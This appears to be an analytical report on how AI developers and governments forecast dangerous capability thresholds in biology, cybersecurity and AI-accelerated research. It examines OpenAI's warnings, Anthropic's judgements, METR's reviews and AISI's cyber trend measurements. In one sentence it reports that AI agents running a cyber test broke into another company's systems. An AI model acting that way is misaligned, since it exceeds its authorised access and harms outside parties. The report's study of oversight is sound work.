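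A numerical limit on perplexity would leave less room for argument than a phrase like "significantly more capable". Perplexity also tends to fall fairly smoothly as training grows, so a developer could estimate in advance when a model would reach the limit. But it is hard to know which perplexity corresponds to a dangerous ability, such as planning a cyberattack.

Perplexity also fails to measure much of what makes a model capable. A company could game the limit, for instance by leaving texts like those in the test out of its training data. A limit could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.

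This kind of training can make a model much better at writing software or using tools without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company at the perplexity limit could therefore keep building more dangerous models without exceeding it. Adding tests of dangerous abilities would help, but such tests stop measuring improvement once models score near the maximum, and they can fail to draw out everything a model can do.

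Step-by-step limits wouldn't remove the need for forecasts either, because a company that wants its safeguards ready when it reaches the next limit has to predict when that will be.

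## Lab forecasts of biological and cyber thresholds, and what followed

No lab policy published by July 2026 required a dated public forecast, but OpenAI has volunteered several rough ones. Since February 2025 it has repeatedly warned that its models were close to a capability threshold in biology or cybersecurity, and readers can compare each warning with what OpenAI later decided.

OpenAI rates a model as high in biology if the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before releasing it. Cybersecurity also has a high level, and above that a critical level for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

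| Date of warning | Threshold and wording | Implied horizon | When OpenAI treated it as met | Gap | Safeguards ready then? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 25, 2025 | High, biology: "in the near future" | Unclear, perhaps months | July 17, 2025 | 4.7 months | Yes |
| April 2025 | High, biology: same wording | Unclear, perhaps months | July 17, 2025 | About 3 months | Yes |
| June 18, 2025 | High, biology: "upcoming AI models" | The next few models | July 17, 2025 | 1 month | Yes |
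| November 2025 | High, cyber: "in the near future" | Unclear, perhaps months | February 5, 2026 | 2–3 months | Yes |
| December 10, 2025 | High, cyber: "each new model could reach" it | From the next model on | February 5, 2026 | 1.9 months | Yes |
| August 7, 2026 | Critical, cyber: "cannot rule out" | Possibly already crossed | August 7, 2026 | None | No |

A "yes" in the last column means that OpenAI said it had activated the safeguards. It doesn't mean that they were good enough.

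### Biology in 2025

The first warning appeared in OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published with a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI rated the tool medium, one level below high, but wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. It repeated the passage almost word for word in April, when it released the o3 and o4-mini models. In June it reported in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that early versions of the new safeguards were already running on o3.

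A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs, and treated it as high capability. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, according to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). The model did no better than earlier ones on a virology test. It got the best score so far on questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but still scored below the median expert. OpenAI argued that although each recent gain looked minor, several together could carry a model over the threshold.

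Small steps like these may never set off an event trigger that compares each model only with the one before it. The developer should measure progress from the last full assessment instead.

Outsiders had little time to act on these warnings. In February OpenAI urged others to prepare, for example by improving the physical security of dangerous materials. In June it announced a biodefence summit for July, the month it released ChatGPT agent.

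Anthropic's preparations give a rough idea of how long such work takes. In October 2024 Anthropic described the stronger safeguards it was building to prevent its models from helping with weapons, including classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time. Dataconomy reported that it introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, about seven months later. If an organisation had started on the day of OpenAI's first warning and taken seven months, it would have finished two months after ChatGPT agent came out. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic had begun before October and may have finished before May.

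Whether safeguards count as ready also depends on the standard they have to meet. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for models that need these protections, so it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

### Cybersecurity in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI used nearly the same sentence about cybersecurity in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, for a coding model released in November 2025. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025), it reported that its models' success rate on exercises from hacking contests had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. It was now planning as though any new model could reach the high level. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach that level, but in February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having done so.

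The contest scores would have been a poor predictor of the date. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the new model did no better on the contest exercises than GPT-5.2-Codex. The older model had fallen short on consistency, which OpenAI measures with a benchmark of real flaws in web applications. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on that benchmark and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%. If both models made three attempts at each of the 34 tasks, the difference is about three successes out of 102, which could easily be chance. OpenAI also weighed other evidence, but a forecaster would have struggled to say in December which of the two models would count as high.

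OpenAI gave no comparable notice for the critical level. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it couldn't rule out critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from tests over the previous few days. In the announcement, OpenAI cited its June 2025 biology warning as a precedent, but no earlier warning about the critical cyber threshold.

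Because the critical level requires protection during development, OpenAI needed the safeguards before it had the test results. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security standard and, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks. Some training had already stopped because AI agents running a cyber test had broken into another company's systems, so the missing forecast can't explain the whole delay. OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that Astra met the critical threshold and released the model two days later.

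### Acting before anyone can prove a crossing

OpenAI followed the same precautionary rule with ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex and, at first, Astra. Under this rule, a developer applies the safeguards for a threshold unless it can rule out that the model has crossed that threshold.

For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI based this decision on "canary thresholds", minimum scores on three cyber tests. Each test covers a skill that past attacks causing severe harm required. If a model fails any of the tests, OpenAI has grounds to rule out that it could carry out such attacks. A model that passes all three might still fail against a real target, because the tests leave out active defenders and much of the clutter of a real network.

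Suppose that before testing, a developer gives a new model a 20% chance of being over the threshold. Every model over the threshold would pass the tests, and so would 30% of models under it. If the model passes, the chance that it is over the threshold is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 45%.

That may well justify strong safeguards, but more than half of such alarms would be false. If the tests were close to saturation, so that 80% of models under the threshold passed, a pass would raise the chance of a crossing only from 20% to 24%. The developer couldn't rule out a crossing, but it would have learned almost nothing from the result.

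A saturated test can therefore trigger the precautionary rule even if the model is no more dangerous. This may already be happening in biology. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra passed three of the four tests for the high level, and OpenAI thought that two of those three might be saturated.

The rule makes forecasting easier in one respect, because a developer has to predict only when its own tests will stop ruling out danger, not when a model will become dangerous. Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build and models become dangerous four months after they start passing the tests. A developer that starts building when a model passes will finish two months late, so it needs to forecast the pass only two months ahead. A developer that waits for proof of danger needs to forecast the danger at least six months ahead. However, nobody knows whether the real interval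 between passing the tests and becoming dangerous is four months, one month or two years.

Nobody can measure the interval because, under the rule, the date of the crossing stays unknown. In September 2026, almost fourteen months after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI still described its high rating in biology as a precaution that further laboratory studies might overturn. The Active Site trial, which found no significant benefit to novices from mid-2025 models, suggests that the July 2025 decision may have come before any model crossed the threshold. But the trial tested particular tasks, and a more persistent novice with better tools might have done better.

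Cyber thresholds are easier to check than biological ones because experts can safely run a model against copies of real software. When OpenAI's staff tested Astra this way, it broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system without their guidance. They had this result 25 days after the warning. For biological thresholds, developers have to wait for human uplift studies, which are slower.

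Even Astra's result left room for disagreement. Irregular, an outside testing company, found that Astra could attack a good deal of real software but had no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI's threshold requires success against "many hardened real-world critical systems", without specifying how many are enough or how hardened they must be.

### Scoring the warnings

OpenAI treated both high thresholds as met within five months of first saying they were near. Its warnings gave no probabilities or deadlines, so their accuracy scores depend on what a reader assumes. If the February 2025 warning meant an 80% chance within six months, its Brier score would be 0.04, where 0 is perfect. If it meant an 80% chance within three months, its score would be 0.64, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would receive. Both scores assume that OpenAI's precautionary decision counts as a crossing.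 If no model had actually crossed the threshold within six months, the six-month reading would also score 0.64.

Journalists also differed in how they interpreted OpenAI's June 2025 post, which referred to "upcoming AI models". Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) presented this as an immediate danger, while Fortune (2025) wrote about the "next generation" of models.

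The five warnings about the high level also count as only two results, because three concerned the same biology decision and two the same cyber decision. None of them could have been proved wrong by any particular date. If GPT-5.3-Codex had not reached the high level, OpenAI could have repeated that a model would soon reach it, as it had done with GPT-5.2-Codex.

OpenAI also chooses which warnings to publish. A company may have internal forecasts that turned out wrong, or may see a threshold approaching and not say so, and outsiders wouldn't know. A vague warning can make a company look responsible and its next product look powerful, and it puts far less of a burden on the company than declaring that a threshold has been crossed.

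The company that makes a forecast also decides whether it came true. The Michael Dukakis Institute, a think tank, praised OpenAI's openness about Astra but objected that OpenAI both defined the "critical" threshold and assesses whether a model has reached it. This also makes the "yes" entries in the table weak evidence that the warnings gave enough notice. OpenAI might have found it easier to treat ChatGPT agent as "high" because the safeguards were ready. Since the model was only slightly better than its predecessors, OpenAI could have defended an earlier or a later date. With Astra, however, OpenAI announced the possible crossing before it had the necessary safeguards, which counts against the suspicion that it always waits until it is ready.

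A company can also change a threshold after making a forecast but before reporting the result. In December 2025 OpenAI described high cyber capability as the ability to develop working attacks on well-defended systems or meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions. In February 2026 it described the same level as removing the bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating at scale, so a model could meet one description but not the other.

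Anthropic has also changed a threshold. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was "not yet" able to help well-resourced groups make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and called the risk low "but with substantial uncertainty". In May Anthropic revised that threshold to match the danger more closely. The new wording may be better, but anyone who had forecast when a model would reach the old threshold would need to make a new forecast.

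### What a scorable warning would contain

To be scorable, a warning needs a probability, a date and a result that doesn't depend on the forecaster's later judgement. In December 2025 OpenAI could have published, for example, "There is a 40% chance by the end of February, and a 75% chance by the end of June, that one of our models will pass all three of our cyber tests in their current versions, with its safeguards switched off."

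If GPT-5.3-Codex had passed those versions in February, the two forecasts would have scored 0.36 and 0.06. The phrase "in their current versions" matters because OpenAI often changes its tests. In July 2025 it replaced its hacking exercises with a harder set, on which models scored roughly 30–50% lower. It also added scenarios to another cyber test for the GPT-5.3-Codex assessment. A developer can keep improving its tests as long as it also runs the old versions until the forecast resolves.

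A model can pass the tests without having the dangerous ability, so the warning should include a second forecast of the chance that a model which passes really has it. A case reported by Fortune (2026) shows why the two forecasts should be separate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits 'high'", while the company said it had no definitive evidence. The first forecast would have resolved in February. Outside experts could settle the second later with a more realistic trial, whose design and deadline the developer had agreed in advance. If nobody ran the trial, only the first forecast could be scored.

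Developers could reduce the selection problem by publishing these numbers with every major model, including those that seem far from a threshold. Readers need to see the 5% forecasts as well as the alarms to judge whether a company can tell quiet periods from dangerous ones. Small probabilities can also be useful for planning. If, in early 2026, OpenAI had put the chance of a critical cyber model by August at even 10%, that might have been enough reason to start on the stricter security controls then, instead of pausing work on Astra while it put them in place.

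## How Anthropic's judgement on automated AI research changed during 2026

The fullest public record of an AI developer revising its view of one threshold is Anthropic's, for AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from this ability "very low", and in November it declared that it had met the threshold.

Anthropic closely watches AI's ability to automate AI research because faster research could bring every other dangerous ability sooner. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic meets the threshold if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress.

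Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, lists the conditions for the second route. The new pace must be double what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and double the fastest pace it has seen over an extended period without that help. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Further acceleration must look likely if the trend continues. Either an observed or an expected doubling can meet the threshold.

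Applying these conditions takes a lot of judgement, since nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. Doubling the pace of progress is also harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

### February: a survey of 16 staff

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, was far from being able to do all the work of its research staff. Anthropic's own tests no longer gave much support for this claim. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one set of machine learning exercises. On another set, modelled on the work of Anthropic's researchers, it scored 0.613. Anthropic had planned to rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher only for models that scored below 0.6.

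The judgement therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic reported that none of them thought three months of work on the software around Opus 4.6 would probably turn it into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Staff said the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

The same people estimated that the model had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. Yet Anthropic's best estimate, held with low confidence, was that its models had improved at a fairly steady rate over the previous year. If both estimates were right, a doubling of staff productivity had not made the company's models improve noticeably faster.

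METR, the nonprofit evaluator, concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The result would have looked the same whether all 16 staff put the chance at 45% or at 1%.

The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic told staff at the start of the survey that it would use the results to decide whether the model needed a higher safety level. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

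Five of the 16 at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them again and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not contact the other 11, so the follow-up could reduce the number of worried staff but not increase it, even if some of the 11 had also misread the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it had only summaries of the conversations.

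One of the five didn't directly answer the question the second time, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this as a "no". The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one didn't say.

METR also criticised the argument the survey was meant to support, which was that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. But if AI did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could speed up enormously even with people still choosing the direction. Anthropic's February report gave this possibility little attention, but by November it had become the main issue.

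METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR finished its review on April 27, when most of the three months covered by the survey question had passed, so it could partly check the forecast against what had happened. This made its agreement more reliable but less useful as a warning.

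Surveys of this kind are still worth running, because they are cheap and can address questions that are hard to study any other way. METR (2026) calls them a flawed but useful complement to other evidence, and says their most severe problem is that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. Anthropic could easily fix some of the other problems, and METR suggests letting staff enter any percentage, surveying more people and wording the questions neutrally.

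### April: a bend in the trend

Anthropic's tests were close to saturation, so it needed a measure that could still track progress. In April, its system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported results from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale.

An index of this kind assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

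expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. A computer takes all the known scores and finds the values of C, D and a that fit them best. If a is 0.1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model 20 points better should score 88%, and one 40 points better 98%. By then the benchmark has nearly saturated, but the same model would score only 50% on a benchmark that is 40 points harder, so researchers can still measure improvement as long as they keep adding hard tests.

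To look for acceleration, Anthropic plotted its models' capabilities against time and chose a date, the breakpoint, at which the pace might have changed. It fitted one straight line to the models before that date and another to those after it. The slope ratio is the second line's slope divided by the first's. A ratio of 1 means the pace hasn't changed, and 2 means it has doubled.

The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. Earlier models had improved by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, which is about five months of improvement at the earlier pace.

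A simplified calculation shows why the breakpoint matters so much. It assumes that every model up to the breakpoint was exactly on the old trend and that the second line runs straight from there to Mythos Preview.

| Breakpoint | Gain expected from the old trend | Actual gain | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months before Mythos Preview | 3.4 points | 9.2 points | 2.7 |
| 6 months before | 6.8 points | 12.6 points | 1.9 |
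| 12 months before | 13.6 points | 19.4 points | 1.4 |

The same model could therefore put Anthropic well above or well below a doubling. One remedy is to let a statistical rule choose the breakpoint. When Epoch AI tested whether AI capabilities had accelerated, one of its methods kept a single straight line unless a bend improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. But with only one model far above the old trend, nobody could tell, even with such a rule, whether progress had sped up for good or had made a single jump.

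The length of software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success was another measure that could have helped to distinguish a general acceleration from a quirk of the index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis of Mythos Preview, estimated by eye that this length had been doubling every three to four months. A speed-up as large as the index's would have cut the doubling time to one to two months, but the analysis found that the trend might have slowed for the latest models.

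Even a definite doubling wouldn't have met the threshold unless AI had helped cause it. Anthropic said human research explained the gains it could identify. It had interviewed the people involved, who confirmed they had made the advances without significant help from AI. The models they had at the time were also from an earlier, less capable generation. Anthropic didn't disclose what the advances were, so outsiders couldn't check its explanation.

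People can probably judge whether AI produced a particular advance more accurately than they can estimate how much it speeds up their work in general. But interviews about identifiable breakthroughs could miss help spread across hundreds of small jobs, such as fixing code or setting up experiments. Anthropic also surveyed 18 staff about Mythos Preview, but even if 18 randomly chosen people all give the same answer, as many as 15% of their colleagues could plausibly disagree.

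In June METR (2026) tested the next model, Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that METR had never seen a public model solve, so METR couldn't use the tasks to measure the limit of its abilities. METR judged that the model was roughly on trend and probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

### August: "not yet by a factor of 2"

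Anthropic's next major judgement came in its August Risk Report, which described the company as it was on July 15, about a month before publication. The report covered "Model 2", which wasn't available to the public and appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release the model.

Anthropic judged that it had not met the threshold, but SiliconANGLE reported that the company was "less confident" in this than before. By then, AI was writing a large majority of the code in Anthropic's products, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and the company's clearest tests had saturated. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, but it now believed that AI had been a key factor in keeping up the faster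 pace since.

Anthropic had also revised the threshold earlier in the summer, so its February and August judgements aren't fully comparable. In February it mainly considered whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. The August threshold required either a model that could replace its entire research staff or a doubling of the pace.

Anthropic's best internal model scored 62.8% on a problem-diagnosis test, and the company took a score of 85% to indicate that a model could fully substitute for its staff. The 22-point gap may close soon, given that the best score on the Cybench cybersecurity test rose 47 points in 2025. The 85% threshold is also an estimate, because no model has reached it and nobody has been able to check whether one that does could replace the staff. Since the test is meant to show whether AI can replace staff, a low score doesn't rule out that AI has already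 doubled the pace of research.

Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version of the report, which it showed to METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

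METR calculated from the figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A probability, such as a 40% chance that Anthropic had already met the threshold, would have shown readers how close the decision was.

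### November: twice as fast, give or take

METR staff then studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, and that METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment for the work.

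METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's capability index, the recent slope was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

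Including models from every developer lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR said the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

Unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible than it had been in April. A single jump affects the slope ratio less as more months of progress at the old rate follow it. If Mythos Preview's 5.8 extra points had been the only departure from the old trend, the ratio a year after the breakpoint would have been about 1.4. METR's main estimate a year after October 2025 was 1.9, which suggests that later models rose further above the old trend. Outsiders who saw only the released models could reasonably have believed there had been just one jump.

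METR estimated that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but stressed that this was a subjective guess and that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the guess is right, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 by which the ratio exceeds 1. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year.

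A ratio near two still doesn't show whether Anthropic had met its threshold, because METR compared the current pace with an average of earlier progress. Anthropic's policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended period of progress before AI helped much. If progress in that period had been 20% faster than the average, for example, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it called it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by July 15. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

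Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, read the public version and went further, arguing in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. She also worked out how much AI must be speeding up researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress.

In an example from Anthropic's policy, doubling the pace of progress raises yearly growth in effective compute from 9-fold to 81-fold. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold in a year, which would take three years at their ordinary 3-fold rate. AI must therefore triple the speed of algorithmic progress to double the speed of progress overall.

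The second step allows for experiments. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that it matters about as much as their labour. In that case, the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to

√(labour × computing power for experiments).

If computing power stays the same, researchers must do nine times as much work to make algorithms improve three times as fast. Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9 after allowing for uncertainty about the overall speedup and AI's share of it. She raises her estimate to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

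In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This is close to Cotra's figure, but the agreement is weak evidence because staff voted with emoji, METR gave the polls very little weight, and Cotra considers her estimate very uncertain. The calculation is more useful for explaining how people could feel 12 times faster at a company whose models were improving only twice as fast.

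The acceleration surprised some close followers of the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI improving AI), notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic's published estimates had been rising quickly. It put the speedup at at least 1.5 times in one system card, about six weeks before METR's report, and at about 1.7 times in another.

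These figures describe the present pace, so they should rise if the pace itself is rising. A run of increases like this can therefore occur without the gradual revision that Nordhaus found among economic forecasters. Outsiders could have told whether Anthropic was updating too slowly only if it had published forecasts for a fixed date, such as the slope ratio it expected for October.

### The share filings

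Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the same time, so it had to describe its risks to investors. In its first filing, on October 26, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. Zinner reports that in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, Anthropic admitted that it had missed such an acceleration in the past and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

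On November 10, Anthropic wrote in a second amendment that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

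A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because they cover different things. The system card assesses one existing model, which Anthropic thought was not close to replacing all its researchers, while the filing covers the whole company, including its future models. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects, so the company can meet the threshold before any of its models does.

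Acting on an expectation gives Anthropic time to prepare. Its plans for this stage include recording all critical AI development work and using AI to watch for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also wants its own testers to find more ways around its safeguards than all outside participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined. Anthropic can't wait for benchmark trends to confirm a doubling before it starts on these measures, because by then the research behind the scores will already have happened.

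Anthropic didn't say in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. So nobody can score the determination as a forecast or work out how long the company has to finish its preparations. Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied and that more reports would follow.

The November determination fits Anthropic's argument that its old rules had discouraged candour, because once declaring a threshold crossed had milder consequences, the company did so based on an expectation. But the share sale may be a better explanation, since a company that hides a known risk from investors can face lawsuits.

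### Two schedules and several horizons

| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic was judging | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Risk Report | Opus 4.6, partly over the next three months | Far from full automation |
| April | Mythos Preview system card | The trend so far | Possibly faster, but not because of AI |
| August | Risk Report | The company as of July 15 | Not met, with less confidence |
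| November 2 | First amendment to the share filing | The near future | "May imminently meet" |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 system card | One current model | Not met, but uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment | Future models and the overall pace | Met |

Most of Anthropic's apparent sudden change of mind in November, shown in the last column, comes from the change in the third column. Questions about an existing model, a past trend and an expected future can have different answers on the same day. Anthropic's record would be much easier to follow if it answered each question separately in every document.

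Anthropic's safety policy allows up to six months between Risk Reports, but the company described this risk to investors in three different ways within fifteen days. The next Risk Report is due in mid-February 2027. Without the share sale, the public might not have learned of the determination until then, although Anthropic had said in the Mythos 5.2 system card that it would soon publish more on acceleration.

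Such a delay matters more when progress is fast. If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, almost four months passed between then and the announcement, enough time at double the old pace for nearly eight months of ordinary progress. If it crossed later, the delay was shorter, and if it hasn't crossed yet, the determination really was an early warning. METR's evidence doesn't settle which is true.

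The share filing was weak as a safety document because it was written to inform investors. In the risk factors, Anthropic can state that it has reached a threshold without giving the reasoning and evidence that a Risk Report must contain. The filing was on a quicker schedule than the Risk Report, so readers learned the conclusion before they could read the explanation.

### Who controlled the evidence

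Anthropic wrote the threshold, revised it and judged whether it had been met. METR's role as an outside check grew over the year, but the amount of important evidence it couldn't publish also grew.

Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review of the February report, but it didn't do so or redact anything. Even an unused veto can make a reviewer more cautious, and readers would not normally know if a company had blocked a critical review. In this case, Anthropic let METR tell people that the review was under way, so they could have noticed if it had never appeared.

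For a preliminary check of Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one staff member and ten business days of access to the model. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Anthropic also held a veto over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a short review of another section of the August report. The reviewers had begun under older terms and expected future reviews to follow different ones.

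METR alone controlled the methods and conclusions of the November assessment. It saw data on unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR could tell readers when a redaction affected its findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

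Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers speed up. That is a serious concern if faster progress is itself dangerous, but Anthropic also has a commercial reason to hide details that could help its competitors. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

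The redacted material included Anthropic's forecasts of how future models would perform, the kind of evidence it based its November determination on. Anthropic could keep the forecasts secret for now but leave dated copies with METR. Once the models exist, METR could publish how accurate the forecasts were without revealing how Anthropic built the models.

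## What governments and laws now require

A government that wants advance warning of dangerous AI capabilities can forecast them itself or require forecasts from the companies that build the models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures the pace of progress itself. The European Union asks developers to estimate when they will reach the next level of risk. The United States tests some models shortly before release, but it doesn't ask for forecasts in its main agreement with developers, signed in September 2026.

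### Britain's measure of cyber progress

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes several revisions of one measurement. The institute gives models self-contained hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a web application, and compares each task with the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. This gives a cyber version of METR's time horizon, again at 80% success. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cyber horizon was 16 minutes. The institute then fits an exponential curve to the best models' results to find how long the horizon takes to double.

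If the doubling time is D months, growth from a horizon of h₀ to one of h takes

D × log₂(h/h₀) months.

Going from 16 minutes to an eight-hour working day is a 30-fold increase, or about 4.9 doublings.

| Date of estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time from 16 minutes to 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold | 39 months |
| February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold | 23 months |

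In three months, the revision cut 16 months from the time a planner would have expected to have, but even the revised trend was too slow. Claude Mythos Preview, announced a little over six months after Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, completed all six of the tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. It and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both did far better than either trend implied. AISI couldn't tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

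The February estimate was fairly robust to the choice of models, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one was left out. But it averaged progress since late 2024, and such an average lags when progress accelerates. For example, if the doubling time were eight months for a year and then dropped to three, the horizon would double 2.5 times in the first 15 months. The average doubling time would then be six months, twice the current one. Averaging keeps forecasters from over-reacting to one surprising model, but planners who need to know how much time is left should also see an estimate based only on recent models.

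The tests are also nearly too easy to measure the newest models. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and the institute limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) so that it can compare old and new models. Results under this limit understate what the newest models can do, but without it the models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon. The institute is building harder tests, including some with active defenders.

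A forecaster who waited for new releases would have missed one of the institute's results. After reporting on Mythos Preview, the institute received a newer version of the same model. The newer version completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

AISI revises its estimates as evidence comes in and doesn't set a time horizon for them. It stresses that its curve isn't a prediction and doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold. The series is therefore a leading indicator, and others have to derive dated probabilities from it. AISI tracks the trend to help governments prepare, and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations. AISI doesn't name any decision that changed when the doubling time fell from 8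 months to 4.7.

### How Washington reacted to one model

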